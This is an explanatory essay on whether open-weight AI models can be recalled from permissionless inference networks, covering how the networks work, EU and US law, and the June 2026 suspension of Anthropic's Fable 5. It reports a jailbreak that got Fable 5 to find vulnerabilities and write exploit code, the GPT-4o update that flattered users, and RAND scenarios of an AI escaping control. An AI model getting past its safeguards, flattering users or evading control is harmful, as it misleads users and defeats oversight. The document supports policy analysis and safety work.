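# Can a deployed AI model be recalled from permissionless inference networks?

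## How permissionless networks run AI models, and what a recall would have to do

A permissionless inference network is a group of computers that runs AI models for the public and that anyone with suitable hardware can join without a central authority's approval. In some networks volunteers supply the machines, and in others the operators earn cryptocurrency tokens. Developers have published most of the models for download. If one of these models turns out to be dangerous or defective, can its developer or a government recall it from strangers' machines, the way a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes or a software company rolls back a bad update?

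A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research project released in 2022, has 176 billion weights and takes up 352 GB at 16 bits per weight. Inference means running the model on a request. Software converts the text into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through the model's layers in a fixed order, and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone with the file and enough memory can do this without the developer's involvement.

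A company that keeps its weights private and sells only the model's answers can recall a bad model by loading a different file, because every copy is on machines it owns or rents. A model becomes open-weight when its developer publishes the weights, usually on a hub such as Hugging Face. The developer then no longer knows how many copies exist or where they are. Permissionless networks depend on such releases. *Decentralized AI* (Olshansky, Rodríguez Colmeiro and Li, 2024), which proposes running language models on a network called POKT, calls for open-source models because only a few operators could supply a closed one.

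### A volunteer swarm

Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) built Petals, the best-documented volunteer design, so that people without a data centre could use models the size of BLOOM. A consumer graphics card holds only a small fraction of such a model, so each node loads as many consecutive layers as fit in its memory. With 8 GB per machine, BLOOM needs 44 nodes. Compressing the weights to 8 bits per number halves that to 22, with almost no loss on standard tests.

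A request starts on the user's own computer, where a program called the client keeps the table that turns tokens into vectors. The client finds nodes that together hold every layer by searching a distributed hash table, a directory that the members' machines store jointly and in which each node regularly announces the layers it is serving. The client measures the delay to nearby nodes, picks the fastest chain and sends its vectors through it, then chooses the next token from the last layer's output. Borzunov and colleagues tried this with 14 machines in homes and university labs across Europe and North America and got about 0.8 tokens per second. Four of the machines were behind firewalls, and a relay protocol carried their traffic.

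When a node disappears, the client can find a new route, resend the inputs it had stored for that node to a substitute, and continue generating the same answer. All nodes also check periodically whether the swarm would run faster if they switched to other layers. If every machine holding certain layers leaves at once, some of the remaining machines switch to those layers. Borzunov and colleagues designed this for unreliable volunteers, but it works the same way when volunteers leave to comply with a recall. A node that takes over new layers must get their weights from somewhere, so the swarm can replace missing layers only while a copy of those weights remains within reach.

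Petals also has a website where people can chat with the model without installing anything. Closing that site would cut off casual users but not people who run the client. Because the nodes that hold the model's first layers can reconstruct a user's text, Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only nodes they trust or to set up their own isolated swarm. A recall notice posted to the public swarm would not necessarily reach an isolated one.

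### A token-paid marketplace

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token for digital work. It is divided into subnets, each with its own task. Subnet 64, Chutes, serves AI models. On Chutes, a node normally holds a whole model, and a request passes through many more parties than in Petals.

To add a model to Chutes, a user of its developer kit writes a short program naming the model and the type of hardware it needs. Chutes builds this into an image, a package containing the software that will run the model. Node operators, whom Bittensor calls miners, run a program that decides which models to load, taking into account which pay best. According to a 2025 version of Chutes's guide for miners, the miner's machine fetches the image from a registry that Chutes hosts. The machine signs the request with the miner's Bittensor key, and a validator checks the signature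 before releasing the image. The weights typically come from Hugging Face, and the node caches them locally so it can start faster next time.

A user can now send a request to Chutes' programming interface, and Chutes sends it straight to a graphics-card node, which computes the answer. Validators test whether the node's hardware and software match the miner's claims, and a miner's share of the token rewards depends on the computing time it has supplied over the past seven days. The user pays Chutes by the token or by the hour.

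POKT divides the same work differently. The network has carried requests for blockchain data since 2020. In 2024, Olshansky and colleagues, who work for companies and a foundation around it, proposed adding AI inference with few changes. In their plan, a "Source" publishes a model and earns a share of the fees. "Suppliers" lock up tokens as a deposit and then run the model. Users send requests through "Gateways", which compete on price and service, or directly to a Supplier. An algorithm on the blockchain counts the requests each Supplier has served and pays accordingly. "Watchers" test quality by posing as ordinary users.

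Two details of that plan would make a recall harder. First, a Supplier need not own the hardware. Olshansky and colleagues describe a single POKT node that passes requests on to machines rented through other networks, so a notice to the Supplier may reach someone who does not hold the weights. Second, a Supplier may not be running the model it advertises. Olshansky and colleagues give the example of an operator who offers a 70-billion-parameter model but secretly serves a 7-billion-parameter one to save money. An operator could likewise keep running a recalled model under another name.

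In another variant, Fortytwo, nodes run different models and rank one another's answers. Its developers, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), report in *Fortytwo* that this ranking scored 85.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 68.7% when the same models simply voted. Recalling one model from such a network would remove some of the contributors, and users might never notice.

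### A sharded protocol

A sharded protocol splits the model across nodes, as Petals does, but the nodes are run by strangers with money at stake. *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) outlines one such protocol. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. The draft describes a framework but does not define wire formats or messages, and its six-month term expired on 3 September 2026.

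These networks separate the work into two planes. On the inference plane, a request passes from the node that holds one layer of the model to the node that holds the next. Each node has a deadline, and the protocol routes around any node that fails or is late. Before computing a step, a node signs a commitment to it, so that others can later prove what the node did. The control plane handles less urgent work, which includes registering identities, holding each participant's deposit, paying rewards, and confiscating part of the deposit when somebody proves misbehaviour.

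Wang and colleagues split the model across machines because many machines have too little memory for a whole one, and their unused capacity goes to waste. In the ideal version of this design, no participant ever holds the full weights, which would matter a great deal for a recall because nobody could keep a working copy. But in their definition an execution node typically runs "one or more model layers", and a node with enough memory could presumably run them all. If the model is open-weight, every participant can also download the complete file from a hub. Sharding can therefore stop people from extracting a model only if the developer has kept the whole file private from the start.

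### Open to join, and still run from one place

A network is permissionless if new nodes can join without anyone's approval. The term doesn't cover who directs the traffic, keeps the registry or pays the nodes, and in many permissionless networks one company does all three.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between distributed and decentralised systems. A distributed system spreads its computing over many places while a central entity coordinates it. A decentralised system uses machines that a community contributes and has no central coordinator. The paper draws the distinction for training, where policy writers often confuse the two, and then applies it to running models. A network can still be centralised if its machines have to synchronise through one server, or if one organisation tells each machine what to do and monitors its status.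 In the paper's assessment, no training protocol had eliminated both forms of centralisation by mid-2025.

By this test Chutes is permissionless and, so far, mostly distributed. Anyone can register as a miner, but the standard configuration in the miner guide lists only one validator, one registry and one programming interface, and all the web addresses belong to chutes.ai. On most Bittensor subnets, a miner's software reads the list of validators from the blockchain. Chutes has miners enter theirs by hand, and explains that running a validator on this subnet is so complex and expensive that it hopes most validators will delegate the job. Miners may add other validators, but it is unclear how many do. The configuration dates from 2025.

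The company would like to change this. In *Last Week in Chutes*, Khan (August 2026) wrote that chutes.ai is one service provider on the network and that the network has to outgrow any single operating company. The plan is a federation of providers in different countries, such as the United States, Britain and Singapore, that all use the same pool of graphics cards. Khan writes that if one country restricts a model, the provider there stops serving it and hands its access to a provider that may lawfully continue, and "the network keeps serving intelligence either way". The federation does not exist yet. If Chutes built it, a recall would need the cooperation of several governments, though each would still have an identifiable company to contact, which the public Petals swarm lacks.

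Petals is much closer to being decentralised. No one owns its directory, clients choose their own routes, and nodes choose which layers to serve. Kryś and colleagues warn that this kind of network allows inference with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention", which people in the field call the "no off-switch" problem. They add that publishing weights does not by itself put a model beyond control, because serving it to many people takes specialised hardware, most of which is in large data centres. A fully peer-to-peer network would weaken that constraint by pooling small machines, but in 2022 Petals ran at about one token per second, which was too slow to weaken it much.

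### How much inference these networks carry

Permissionless networks run very little AI inference compared with ordinary cloud providers. *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*, an article on the Bittensor trade site TAO Daily, gives the highest figure for Chutes, roughly 160 billion tokens in a single day. A node with Nvidia's H200 chip cost about $0.77 an hour at that time because of the token rewards. That market has since largely disappeared as chips became scarce.

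The personal website Own Your Mind disputes that the 160 billion reflects everyday use. It cites figures from OpenRouter, a large gateway that passes requests on to many providers and publishes the volume for each. Chutes' traffic there peaked at about 42 billion tokens a day on 7 February 2026, fell to between 8 and 12 billion by late March, and was about 6.8 billion at the latest count. Both sets of numbers can be right, because OpenRouter doesn't count requests that customers send directly to Chutes. The OpenRouter figures are best read as a minimum that outsiders can check, and the 160 billion as a count for a record day, supplied by Chutes' own side.

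Either way, the share is small. Asplund's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026) reports that OpenRouter as a whole handled more than 3 trillion tokens a day in mid-2026. Models from just four Chinese open-weight developers later accounted for about 6 trillion, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). Activant Capital reports that Fireworks, a conventional company that hosts open-weight models, says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, more than 150 times Chutes' best day. POKT's proposal advertises 740 billion requests since 2020, but those were blockchain look-ups, not AI requests.

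So if a developer had to recall a popular open-weight model tomorrow, nearly all of its traffic would be going through companies that have offices and lawyers and can stop serving it. The permissionless networks matter because they might keep serving the model afterwards. Their catalogues are current enough to make this possible. In August 2026, Khan was advertising DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that led the surge in Chinese models on OpenRouter. But it is doubtful that the networks could handle a rush of displaced users while chips remain scarce.

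### What the law means by a recall

In European product law, a recall gets back a product that has already reached consumers, and a withdrawal stops one that is still in the supply chain. The EU's AI Act adapts both terms to software. Under point 16 of its *Article 3*, a recall is any measure "aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of an AI system that deployers already have, or aiming to take the system out of service or disable its use. Under point 17, a withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. The July 2026 amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left both definitions unchanged.

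Both definitions make assumptions that may not hold on a permissionless network. They assume there is a provider, meaning a person or body that develops a system or model and places it on the market under its own name. Meta and DeepSeek fit that description. Someone who alters a published model and uploads the result under a pseudonym may technically fit it too, but an authority would first have to find them.

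A recall also requires deployers. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A miner who earns tokens by serving a model is clearly doing business, but it is arguable whether the miner is a deployer, a distributor or something else. A Petals volunteer who lends a gaming computer to strangers could well claim the exception for personal activity.

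A recall also needs something to return or disable. Sending back a copy of the weights leaves the original on the holder's disk, so "return" in the definition means little unless the holder also deletes the original. Disabling works where somebody controls the running service. The definition depends on a measure's aim, not its success, so a notice that nine in ten nodes ignored would still legally be a recall.

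Point 16 defines recall for AI systems, which are finished products, whereas a network node typically loads a bare model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that providers of general-purpose models "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 3 does not separately define recall for models, so one has to borrow the definition for systems. The Commission can address this request only to the provider, and the article gives it no power over a node, validator or gateway that serves the same weights.

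European Union lawmakers have in effect conceded that developers can do less about a model once they have published its weights. The EU's July 2026 amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If people get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but an explanatory recital limits these to what is reasonable given how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. Providers that keep "effective control", for instance through a website, are expected to do more.

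Technical proposals for controlling models in use have a similar gap. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on running models, and found that the underlying technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial production. He distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who sends requests. His ratings assume that the deployer cooperates, and they rest on evidence from four large vendors. They do not cover models that people host on consumer hardware.

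### Three aims and six layers

People who call for a recall may want one or more of three things. A *service stop* means the model no longer answers requests. *Copy removal* means nobody can obtain the weights any more and those who have copies delete them. *Replacement*, or rollback, moves users to an earlier or corrected version.

Any of these can happen without the others. If Chutes delisted a model, service there would stop, but anyone could still download the file from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted the file, nodes with a cached copy could keep running the model. The sample settings in Chutes's 2025 guide allow each node 850 GB of cached models for up to 30 days, and the guide encourages operators with plenty of disk space to raise the limits.

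Replacement may be the easiest aim to achieve when a network's participants cooperate, but also the easiest for them to evade when they don't. Borzunov and colleagues sketched how it might work in Petals. Nodes would list the model versions they support, users would specify the version they want, and a new version would be added as a new group of layers that gradually replaces the old one. The scheme relies on everyone preferring the newer version, but people who have trained add-ons for the old one have a reason to keep using it, as does anyone who liked the behaviour that prompted the recall.

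Whatever its aim, a recall has to act on at least one of six layers in these networks. *Residual availability* is what remains of the service or the copies after the recall.

| Layer | Where it appears | What acting on it could achieve | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published copies | Hugging Face and other hubs; in POKT's plan also storage networks such as Arweave | Copy removal; new nodes cannot fetch the weights | Copies on nodes and private disks |
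| Network registry | Petals' shared directory; Chutes' image registry; the control plane of a sharded protocol | Service stop, because clients cannot find nodes or nodes cannot load the software | Nodes already running, if users can reach them another way |
| Validators | Chutes' validator; POKT's Watchers, in a looser sense; none in Petals | Service stop, if validators withhold traffic or rewards | Nodes that answer to another validator or work unpaid |
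| Nodes | Volunteers, miners, Suppliers | All three aims, one machine at a time | Operators who refuse or whom nobody can identify |
| Gateways | Petals' chat site; Chutes' programming interface; POKT's Gateways; OpenRouter | Service stop or replacement for users who come that way | Direct access to nodes, where the design allows it |
| Payments | Token rewards and user fees; none in Petals | Service stop, by making the work unprofitable | Volunteers and operators with other income |

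The number of separate decisions a recall requires depends on who controls these layers. At Chutes, the registry, the main validator and the programming interface all trace back to one operating company, so a single decision could cover three rows of the table. The company could stop sending work to the miners, but it could not delete the model from their disks. Under POKT's plan, anyone seeking a recall would have to persuade each of the rival Gateways and Suppliers, and a user refused by every Gateway could still go directly to a Supplier. For Petals, the validator and payment rows are empty and nobody owns the directory, so a recall could act only on the published copies, the chat site and the volunteers.

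## What happens when a shutdown channel exists, and which incident plans assume one

A shutdown channel is a working way for an identified party to stop a model from running. The US government used one on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, no customer anywhere could use either model.

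### The Fable 5 suspension

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company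 had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats the claim.

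Accounts differ on whether the government made a request before issuing the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Fortune's source said the company had received no earlier word of a national security threat. If Sacks is right, Anthropic turned down a request and then obeyed an order within hours. Someone trying to recall a model from anonymous node operators can ask them to withdraw it, but has no identifiable party to serve with an order.

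Commerce loosened the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

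### One company controlled every copy

The shutdown stopped the service completely. Rozenshtein points out that when a company serves a model through a programming interface, the weights never leave its servers. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it could cut off access there too, and on 30 June it still had to reopen all three.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to search their software for aliases and fallback rules that pointed to the suspended models, and to check whether any vendor was still routing requests to them. Customers faced broken software and possible legal exposure, but the suspended models could no longer answer requests sent through a link they had missed. No outsider had a copy of the models, so removing copies never came up. Replacing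 the models was fairly simple because Anthropic's other models stayed online.

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter would have shut down the company's own service but left every downloaded copy running. In Anthropic's tests of other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is correct, the capability that alarmed the government remained available throughout the suspension on a model that a letter to Anthropic could not shut down. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce about this in a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

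### The law behind the order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately notify a single company that certain exports now require a licence, with immediate effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the risk of exports reaching such services as his reason.

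Neither ground fits the order well. It covered every foreign national, whatever their country, and treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly points out that someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

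Commerce might argue that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. That is also possible, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as an export. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

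The regulations have a larger gap for open-weight models, because they exempt software that is already in wide circulation. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export controls most clearly, since they are the technology itself. But a developer who publishes them for anyone to download may well have exempted them. The legal tool that stopped Fable 5 would therefore be weakest against the models that permissionless networks serve.

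### Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI had used the same kind of control a year earlier to replace a model. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users, though some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI wrote a week later that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

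No user had to agree to any of this, and some would have refused a later change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Users who objected to a similar change in an open-weight model could have kept the old file.

### What the incident plans require once weights are public

Lawmakers and developers have also written plans for dealing with dangerous models. The table covers the main laws and codes and two U.S. House bills before Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

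| Plan | Who must act | What they must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The provider of a general-purpose model | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model if the Commission requests it | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers who have signed it | Withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable; report serious incidents | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
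| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most capable models | Publish a plan for safety incidents and report them | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Much the same, with a 72-hour reporting deadline | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that serve a very costly model and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Keep the ability to stop inference; obey emergency orders | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
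| FRONTIER Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Publish an incident plan; obey orders to suspend or restrict a model | Bill, introduced July 2026 |

Of these, Article 93 is the only one already in force that lets an authority seek a recall. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the enforcement powers. A provider that ignores a request now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk another way. But a provider that had published the weights could delete its own upload, warn the users it knew about and argue that it had done everything in its power.

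The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, commits signatories to withdraw or recall a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. They also promise to protect its weights from theft, but only until they publish the weights for download or securely delete them. The recall promise still applies after publication, when signatories no longer have the control needed to carry it out. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, declined to sign the code in July 2025.

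SB 53's security clause also covers only unreleased weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This duty could apply even when the harm comes from a downloaded copy, but the law gives no one the power to order a shutdown. The New York legislature's original RAISE Act went further and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have applied only before release, and amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it.

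The developers' own safety frameworks are more explicit about shutdown. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, Anthropic promised to take a model out of service and substitute a less capable one if it couldn't contain the model's risks, and to delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta makes the important decision before release, keeping a model inside the company if it would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

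When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned that attackers might retrain the models to remove their safeguards, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add new protections or revoke access.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams had already set out the main ideas in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an incident-response framework for developers. Its responses to a dangerous model ranged from restricting particular users or features to shutting the model down. They advised developers to keep control over access, and stated that the framework did not apply to open-source models because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Their examples of such models were BLOOM and Llama 2, which volunteers were already running on Petals.

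California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to have a way to carry out a "full shutdown" in place before training began. The final text limited this requirement to training runs and to models that the developer controlled. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had narrowed it after open-source developers objected that they could not switch off a copy on someone else's computer. A separate clause would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who were training or running models. That clause could have covered copies outside the developer's control, but only those running on rented clusters large enough to qualify.

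RAND, an American research organisation, has looked at a more extreme emergency, in which an AI system escapes human control. In its 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND urges governments and developers to agree in advance how to detect such an event, whom to alert and how to contain it.

Later that year RAND's Michael Vermeer considered what could still be done if a hostile AI had already spread around the world. His options were specialised software to hunt it down, a shutdown of the global internet, and high-altitude nuclear detonations to disable electronics. All carried serious risks, and he doubted that any would reliably work. A permissionless network is a much milder problem because people choose to run the model and can choose to stop, but his list shows how quickly the options become drastic once copies are widespread.

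### What Congress is considering

The AI Kill Switch Act uses the language of the 2023 framework, calling for "graduated deployment-corrections" that range from slowing a model down to moving users to an earlier version. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to stop inference. The company would have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would check. It would also have to preserve the weights rather than delete them, which is useful for an investigation. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

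Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says its text as written does not cover open-weight models. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) gives his reason: once developers release a model, people can change it however they like, so working with the company no longer fixes anything.

The text is slightly broader, applying to companies that operate a model and offer it to others, whether or not they trained it. A very large commercial host of open-weight models might therefore qualify, but no permissionless network is likely to. If Chutes matched its record of 160 billion tokens every day and charged a dollar per million, it would take in about $58 million a year, less than an eighth of the threshold. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, which would probably cover Petals volunteers.

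The FRONTIER Act covers publication more directly. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying, and it lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could be very effective before publication. Afterwards, it would stop the developer from distributing more copies, but the bill's security duties, like California's, cover only unpublished weights.

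The executive branch has its own voluntary scheme, under which developers give the government early access to new models. Tech Policy Press criticises the scheme for excluding open-weight models and attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by Nvidia. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese open-weight developers, including the trade blacklist. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected some Chinese companies to be blacklisted.

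### Who should be able to order a shutdown

Rozenshtein finds the legal theory behind the June order plausible. He objects that the government acted without standards, on contested technical facts and amid personal conflicts, and he wants Congress to establish criteria and a process. S&P Global (2026) reports testimony that supports part of this complaint. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

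Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and long-standing advocate of open models, argues that people should not have to rely on AI that somebody else can cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser make a similar argument about countries. They note that the day after the suspension, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and other developers soon advertised models free of American export controls.

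They present these releases as responses to the suspension. That may be true of the marketing, but leading models take too long to train for the models themselves to have been a response. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026, and much of that growth must have come before June. Even so, the incentive they describe is real, and it is awkward for anyone who favours recalls, because each time a government uses a shutdown channel, customers have another reason to choose models that lack one.

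In its June statement, Anthropic argued that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. But it disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

In October the company circulated its own draft law, described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

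Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an interest in a high bar. Fable 5 would have stayed online, according to Anthropic's own account of the jailbreak. The Kill Switch Act would set the bar lower, at ten deaths or $100 million in damage from a model's unintended behaviour, and would let Homeland Security act before going to court. Requiring a judge's approval first protects developers from arbitrary orders. The delay may be tolerable for a model behind an interface, because the developer can restrict the service while the judge decides. But people could keep downloading a newly published open-weight model during the hearing.

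## Removing leaked or withdrawn weights from model hubs and code sites

Developers who regret publishing a model can quickly delete their own upload. Copies that other people have uploaded are harder to remove, because only the uploader or the company that runs the site can delete them. A developer can ask that company to remove a copy on the grounds that it infringes copyright or that the model breaks the site's rules. Removal wouldn't affect nodes that have already cached the model, but it would make it harder for new nodes to start running it.

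### How a copyright takedown works

Section 512 of US copyright law, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, shields websites from damages over what their users upload if they remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, only the owner or someone the owner has authorised may send a takedown notice. The notice identifies the work and the location of the copy. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and must swear under penalty of perjury that they are the owner or the owner's agent. The sender doesn't need a lawyer, a court order or a registered copyright.

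The site must then remove the material "expeditiously", for which the law sets no fixed deadline, and tell the uploader. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury, giving a name and address and agreeing to be sued in a federal court. The site forwards this to the original sender and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender has gone to court by then. The owner of an American work must register the copyright before suing. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be liable for the damages and legal fees of the uploader and the site, and a knowingly false counter-notice carries the same risk.

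Sites can ignore a notice, but they then lose their protection. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* puts the potential liability at up to $150,000 for a single claim, which explains why large American hosts comply. If a notice covers only some files in a repository (a project's folder of files), GitHub gives the user about one business day to remove them. If it covers all of them, GitHub disables the whole repository without first asking the user for changes. Hugging Face has a similar process. Its policy, as recorded in August 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, gives the complainant 14 business days to take legal action after a valid counter-notice.

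The procedure could also help a recall by identifying the uploader. The owner can ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena requiring the site to disclose who uploaded the file. Developers often have no other way to identify someone who publishes a model under a pseudonym.

### Why the procedure fits weights badly

A takedown notice has to identify a copyrighted work, and it is not settled whether weights are one. American copyright protects what human authors create. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors, and nobody chooses them individually. A developer could argue that people chose the training data and the model's design, or that weights form part of a computer program. Weights are further from human authorship than ordinary software written by an AI model, and *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) raises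 the same doubt about that software, since American courts have refused copyright to works an AI made on its own.

Doubt about whether copyright covers weights may not matter much at first. GitHub checks that a takedown notice is complete and leaves the merits to the two sides, so a developer can get weights removed without proving that copyright covers them. The question would come up only if the uploader sent a counter-notice and the developer had to sue. An anonymous uploader has good reason not to send one, because it requires a real name.

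The licence is a bigger obstacle for the models that permissionless networks mostly serve. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone an irrevocable right to copy and redistribute the files as long as they follow a few conditions. Deleting the original upload doesn't cancel that right. The U.S. Copyright Office lists a valid licence as an example of grounds for a counter-notice. A developer who swore that the copying was unauthorised, knowing that the licence allowed it, would risk paying damages. Meta's Llama licences give the developer more control, because Meta can end them and require deletion, but only if the user has broken the terms.

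A DMCA notice must be based on copyright, not on the danger a model poses, and GitHub tells people to use the process only for copyright complaints. A government agency with proof that a model helped people build weapons could not send a valid notice, because it doesn't own the work. The company that trained the model could send one, provided it had never licensed the weights to the public. The DMCA is therefore far better suited to removing leaked weights than to recalling an openly released model.

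### When the weights contain someone else's work

Copyright could also give outsiders a claim against a model. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, against the American music generator Suno. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA had prompted Suno with only the lyrics, title and musical style of each song. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts per song to get the outputs it relied on.

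A Munich court rejected Suno's argument that its weights hold only general statistical patterns. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains that the judges inferred from the outputs that two versions of the model had memorised the songs, and held that storing those versions on German servers was itself an unlawful reproduction. They ordered Suno to stop offering the model in Germany and to stop storing the songs in it "as parameters or other data structures", as PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* puts it. Since nobody can simply remove six songs from a set of weights, Suno would probably have to retrain the model or withdraw it from the country.

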